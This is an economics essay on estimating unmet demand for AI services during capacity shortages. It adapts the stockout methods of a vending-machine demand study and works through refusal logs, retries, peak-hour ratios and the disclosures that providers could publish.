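When a vending machine runs out of Snickers, it loses some Snickers sales and sells a few more Twix bars. Conlon and Mortimer (2013), in *Demand Estimation under Incomplete Product Availability*, used such stockouts to learn which snacks people see as substitutes. The details here come from the 2010 revision of their working paper of the same title (Conlon and Mortimer, 2008).

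The data came from 54 vending machines at Arizona State University that reported sales and stock about every four hours. If Snickers ran out between noon and 4 p.m., the record doesn't show whether a customer bought a Twix before or after the Snickers ran out. About 17 percent of the data came from periods in which something ran out.

The researchers again used EM. They guessed customers' preferences and used that guess to estimate how many people had come before the last Snickers bar was sold. They used this estimate to divide the other products' sales into those made before and after the bars ran out, then estimated the preferences again and repeated the process.

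They then predicted a week's sales for a typical busy machine that never ran out of anything:

| Treatment of periods when a product ran out | Predicted weekly sales |
|---|---|
| Divide the sales with EM | 250 |
| Assume that everything was in stock | 245 |
| Drop periods with an unclear sell-out time | 229 |

Dropping the unclear periods lowered the estimated total by 8 percent, because products run out when demand is high. Ignoring the shortages lowered it by only 2 percent, but the errors for individual products were much larger. In a simulation that removed the two best sellers in each category, the corrected model estimated 8 to 12 percent more lost profit than the model that assumed full stock. For chips alone, one version of the corrected model estimated a loss of $10.32, compared with $2.41 from the uncorrected model.

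Unserved demand is harder to estimate for AI than for these snacks, for two reasons. First, most of the snacks were out of stock no more than 2 or 3 percent of the time, while Anthropic tightened allowances at busy hours from March to early May 2026. Second, whether a particular customer finds the Snickers gone is largely chance, which lets Conlon and Mortimer treat stockouts as a natural experiment. AI shortages often follow the release of a better model, so demand on the limited days differs from demand on earlier days for reasons other than the limit.

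### Data that could serve the same purpose for AI

All these methods need to know when a limit applied and what customers did when it didn't. Five kinds of AI data could help:

| Evidence | What is public in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Refused requests | No regular figures from the leading developers |
| Use at quiet hours | Hourly patterns from a few smaller platforms |
| Customers or regions without limits | Almost nothing |
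| Open models that many companies host | Weekly use by model on OpenRouter |
| Use before and after a limit is lifted | The dates of many changes, but rarely the use |

Researchers have published very large records of AI requests, but these cover the requests that a platform served. *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) covers 6.12 billion requests from about 315,000 users of one hosting platform, and *FineServe* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) covers 1.48 billion from another. Both datasets include each request's arrival time, model and token counts, but neither lists a field for refusals. *BurstGPT* (2024), an earlier paper on a public dataset, discusses failure rates, but requests can fail because of faulty software as well as insufficient computing capacity.

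An analyst can use quiet hours to estimate demand in busy ones only if demand has a daily cycle. Zhu cites a public marketplace where the busiest hour of the day has 2.6 times the traffic of the quietest. Nixon and colleagues also found a clear pattern, with most traffic on weekday afternoons and evenings in UTC. But Zhang and colleagues saw no pronounced daily cycle in the number of requests, which they attribute to their platform's worldwide customers.

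Unserved demand can be estimated by comparing capped customers with customers who have no limits. Suppose companies with reserved capacity increase their use by 50 percent over a quarter, while capped customers increase theirs by 20 percent. If both groups would otherwise have grown equally, the capped customers wanted 25 percent more than they got (1.5 ÷ 1.2 = 1.25). The assumption of equal growth is doubtful because providers tend to cap the heaviest users, whose demand may have been growing fastest. A comparison between regions has a similar weakness if a provider builds its spare capacity where it expects the most growth.

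Open models have the best public data. When one host is full, customers can send the same request to another, so total use of the model is less likely to hit a ceiling. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* rebuilt weekly OpenRouter figures for each model from November 2023 to October 2026, partly from 437 archived copies of the site. The figures cover requests and tokens and can be broken down by type of use, such as programming or translation. An analyst could compare a capped model with open models doing the same kind of work.

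Open models are still an imperfect comparison. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) found that hosts of the same model differ in speed, price and reliability, so customers may not accept just any host with spare capacity as a substitute. An open model's growth may also include customers a capped rival turned away. Adding that growth to an estimate of the rival's lost demand would count those customers twice, as the airlines did.

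The overflow may be smaller than Fradkin's work on multi-model applications suggests. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) reports that only 35.8 percent of applications on OpenRouter used two or more models in the latest month of its data, and that the median application sent all its tokens to one model. These figures don't rule out permanent switching, though, because an application that replaced Claude with an open model would also use only one.

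Lifting a limit comes closest to an experiment, but the estimate depends on when use is measured. Suppose use is 100 units a week under a limit, jumps to 150 in the first week without it, and settles at 130. Some of the first week's use was probably work that customers had postponed, so 130 is the better estimate of weekly demand. Waiting longer gives a more accurate estimate only if no new model or price cut arrives in the meantime. Anthropic's limit increases in May 2026 would have been a good test if the company had published daily use.

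### Estimating peak demand from quiet hours

Suppose customers used a service twice as much at peak hours as at off-peak hours before a shortage. During the shortage, off-peak use is 40 units and the provider caps peak use at 60. If demand still follows the old ratio, peak demand is 2 × 40 = 80 units, and the provider leaves 20 units unserved.

But the cap has also led some customers to work at other times. If they moved 5 units from peak to off-peak hours, true off-peak demand is only 35 and latent peak demand is 70. The shortfall at the peak is then 10 units, half the first estimate.

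The error is larger for total use, because the provider did serve the 5 units that moved:

| | Ignoring the move | Allowing for it |
|---|---|---|
| Off-peak demand | 40 | 35 |
| Peak demand | 80 | 70 |
| Total demand | 120 | 105 |
| Total served | 100 | 100 |
| Never served | 20 | 5 |

With r as the normal ratio of peak to off-peak demand and m as the number of units that moved, the demand that the provider never served is:

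unserved = (r + 1) × (40 − m) − 100

At a ratio of 2, each unit that moved lowers the estimate by 3. The method mistakenly included that unit in the off-peak figure, which it multiplied by 2 to estimate the peak. Providers encourage such moves with off-peak discounts and peak-hour metering, so the method is least reliable for the companies that manage their shortages most actively.

The normal ratio of peak to off-peak use can also change. Agents that work through the night raise off-peak use even without a shortage, so an analyst who applies last year's ratio to this year's nights will overestimate peak demand. If the quiet hours are also at capacity, the analyst will underestimate it, because the off-peak figure of 40 then reflects the capacity limit rather than what people wanted.

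### Retries, discouraged users and permanent limits

A provider's log of refusals can overstate unserved demand because it counts requests rather than jobs, and programs that use AI models often try again automatically after a refusal. Suppose a provider turns away 1,000 jobs at the first attempt. Of these, 600 succeed on the second try, and the other 400 give up after five refusals. The log contains 600 + 400 × 5 = 2,600 refusals, although the provider left only 400 jobs undone. If a rival serves half of those 400, the industry as a whole failed to serve only 200.

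To merge the retries, the provider has to know which requests belong to the same job. *SMetric* (2026) collected two hours of peak traffic from a paid coding-agent service in May 2026. The requests carried no session identifier, so *SMetric* had to reconstruct the sessions afterwards. It also recorded a coded fingerprint of each request's content and whether a person or an agent had triggered it, which would help separate repeated attempts from new work.

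A refusal log can also undercount unserved demand from agents. If an agent needs 50 requests to finish a task but gives up when the provider refuses the first, the log records only that one.

Some demand never reaches the provider. A programmer who expects her allowance to run out by noon may not start a large job, and a company may choose not to build a product on a model that is often unavailable. Logs don't record this demand because no request is sent. It might appear long after the limit is lifted, once people trust the service again, but by then newer models will also have attracted users, making the two sources of growth hard to separate.

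Hotels have had similar trouble recording the callers they turned away. One person might call several times, and staff could not always tell whether a caller had not booked because the hotel was full or because the room cost too much.

No method can recover demand if the limit binds for every customer at every hour in the record. Expectation-maximization (EM) will still produce an estimate, but it will depend entirely on the assumed distribution of demand. The record gives only a lower bound, and an upper bound has to come from other evidence, such as customers' budgets or a later period with spare capacity.

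### Reporting a range

These problems are a good reason to publish a range together with the assumptions behind each end. In the example, suppose the normal ratio of peak to off-peak demand could be anywhere from 1.8 to 2.2, and that customers moved between 0 and 5 units. With 100 units served, the demand that the provider never served would be:

| Normal ratio | Nothing moved | 5 units moved |
|---|---|---|
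| 1.8 | 12 | 0 |
| 2.0 | 20 | 5 |
| 2.2 | 28 | 12 |

The formula gives −2 for the top right entry. Customers cannot have used more than they wanted, so the lowest possible figure is zero, and at a ratio of 1.8 they must have moved fewer than 5 units. The analyst should report unserved demand as 0 to 28 percent of served use, rather than as a single estimate of 20 percent, because the result depends heavily on two numbers she doesn't know.

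A second method can narrow the range. If a refusal log with the retries merged yields an estimate of 4 to 15 percent, and the assumptions behind both methods hold, the answer lies within those bounds. If the log yields 40 to 60 percent, at least one assumption is wrong, and averaging the two results would hide the conflict.

Tracking AI progress usually requires estimating growth, so uncertainty about unserved demand matters at both the start and end of the period. Suppose served use tripled in a year, and unserved demand was zero at the start and 0 to 28 percent of served use at the end. Latent demand then grew between 3-fold and 3.84-fold. If the 0 to 28 percent range also applies to the start, growth could be as low as 2.3-fold (3 ÷ 1.28).

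The AI Futures Project's curve links tenfold revenue growth to 15 index points. If revenue grows in step with use, growth of 2.3-fold to 3.84-fold corresponds to about 5.5 to 9 points on this curve, while served use without any adjustment gives 7. The range is wide, but even its upper end is well below 15 points. It leaves out discouraged users, and a large number of them could raise the upper end.

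### Disclosures that would narrow the range most

Providers could remove much of this uncertainty without naming customers or revealing how many chips they have. Four monthly figures would help most, ideally for each major model and separately for subscribers and customers who pay per token:

- **The share of hours in which the provider refused or delayed work for lack of capacity.** This is the AI equivalent of an airline's record of when a fare was open. It would show which sales figures measure demand and which are only lower limits.
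- **The number of separate jobs refused, with retries merged, and the share completed within a day.** The second part would distinguish lost work from postponed work.
- **Use by hour of the day, as a percentage of the busiest hour,** including figures from before the shortage. In the example, knowing that the normal ratio was 2 would narrow the range from 0–28 to 5–20. Knowing instead that 5 units had moved would narrow it to 0–12, and knowing both would leave a single answer of 5.
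- **Use by the same group of customers for several weeks before and after each change in limits.** Following one group would keep new sign-ups from looking like unmet demand among existing customers.

If a provider published only one of these measures, the share of hours with a shortage would be the most useful. An analyst could then exclude the affected periods or treat usage in them as a lower limit on demand, even if she could not estimate how much demand went unserved. Customers who switch providers would still be counted twice, as a refusal at one company and a sale at another. Correcting for this would require several providers to report on the same basis, or a survey of what customers did after being refused.
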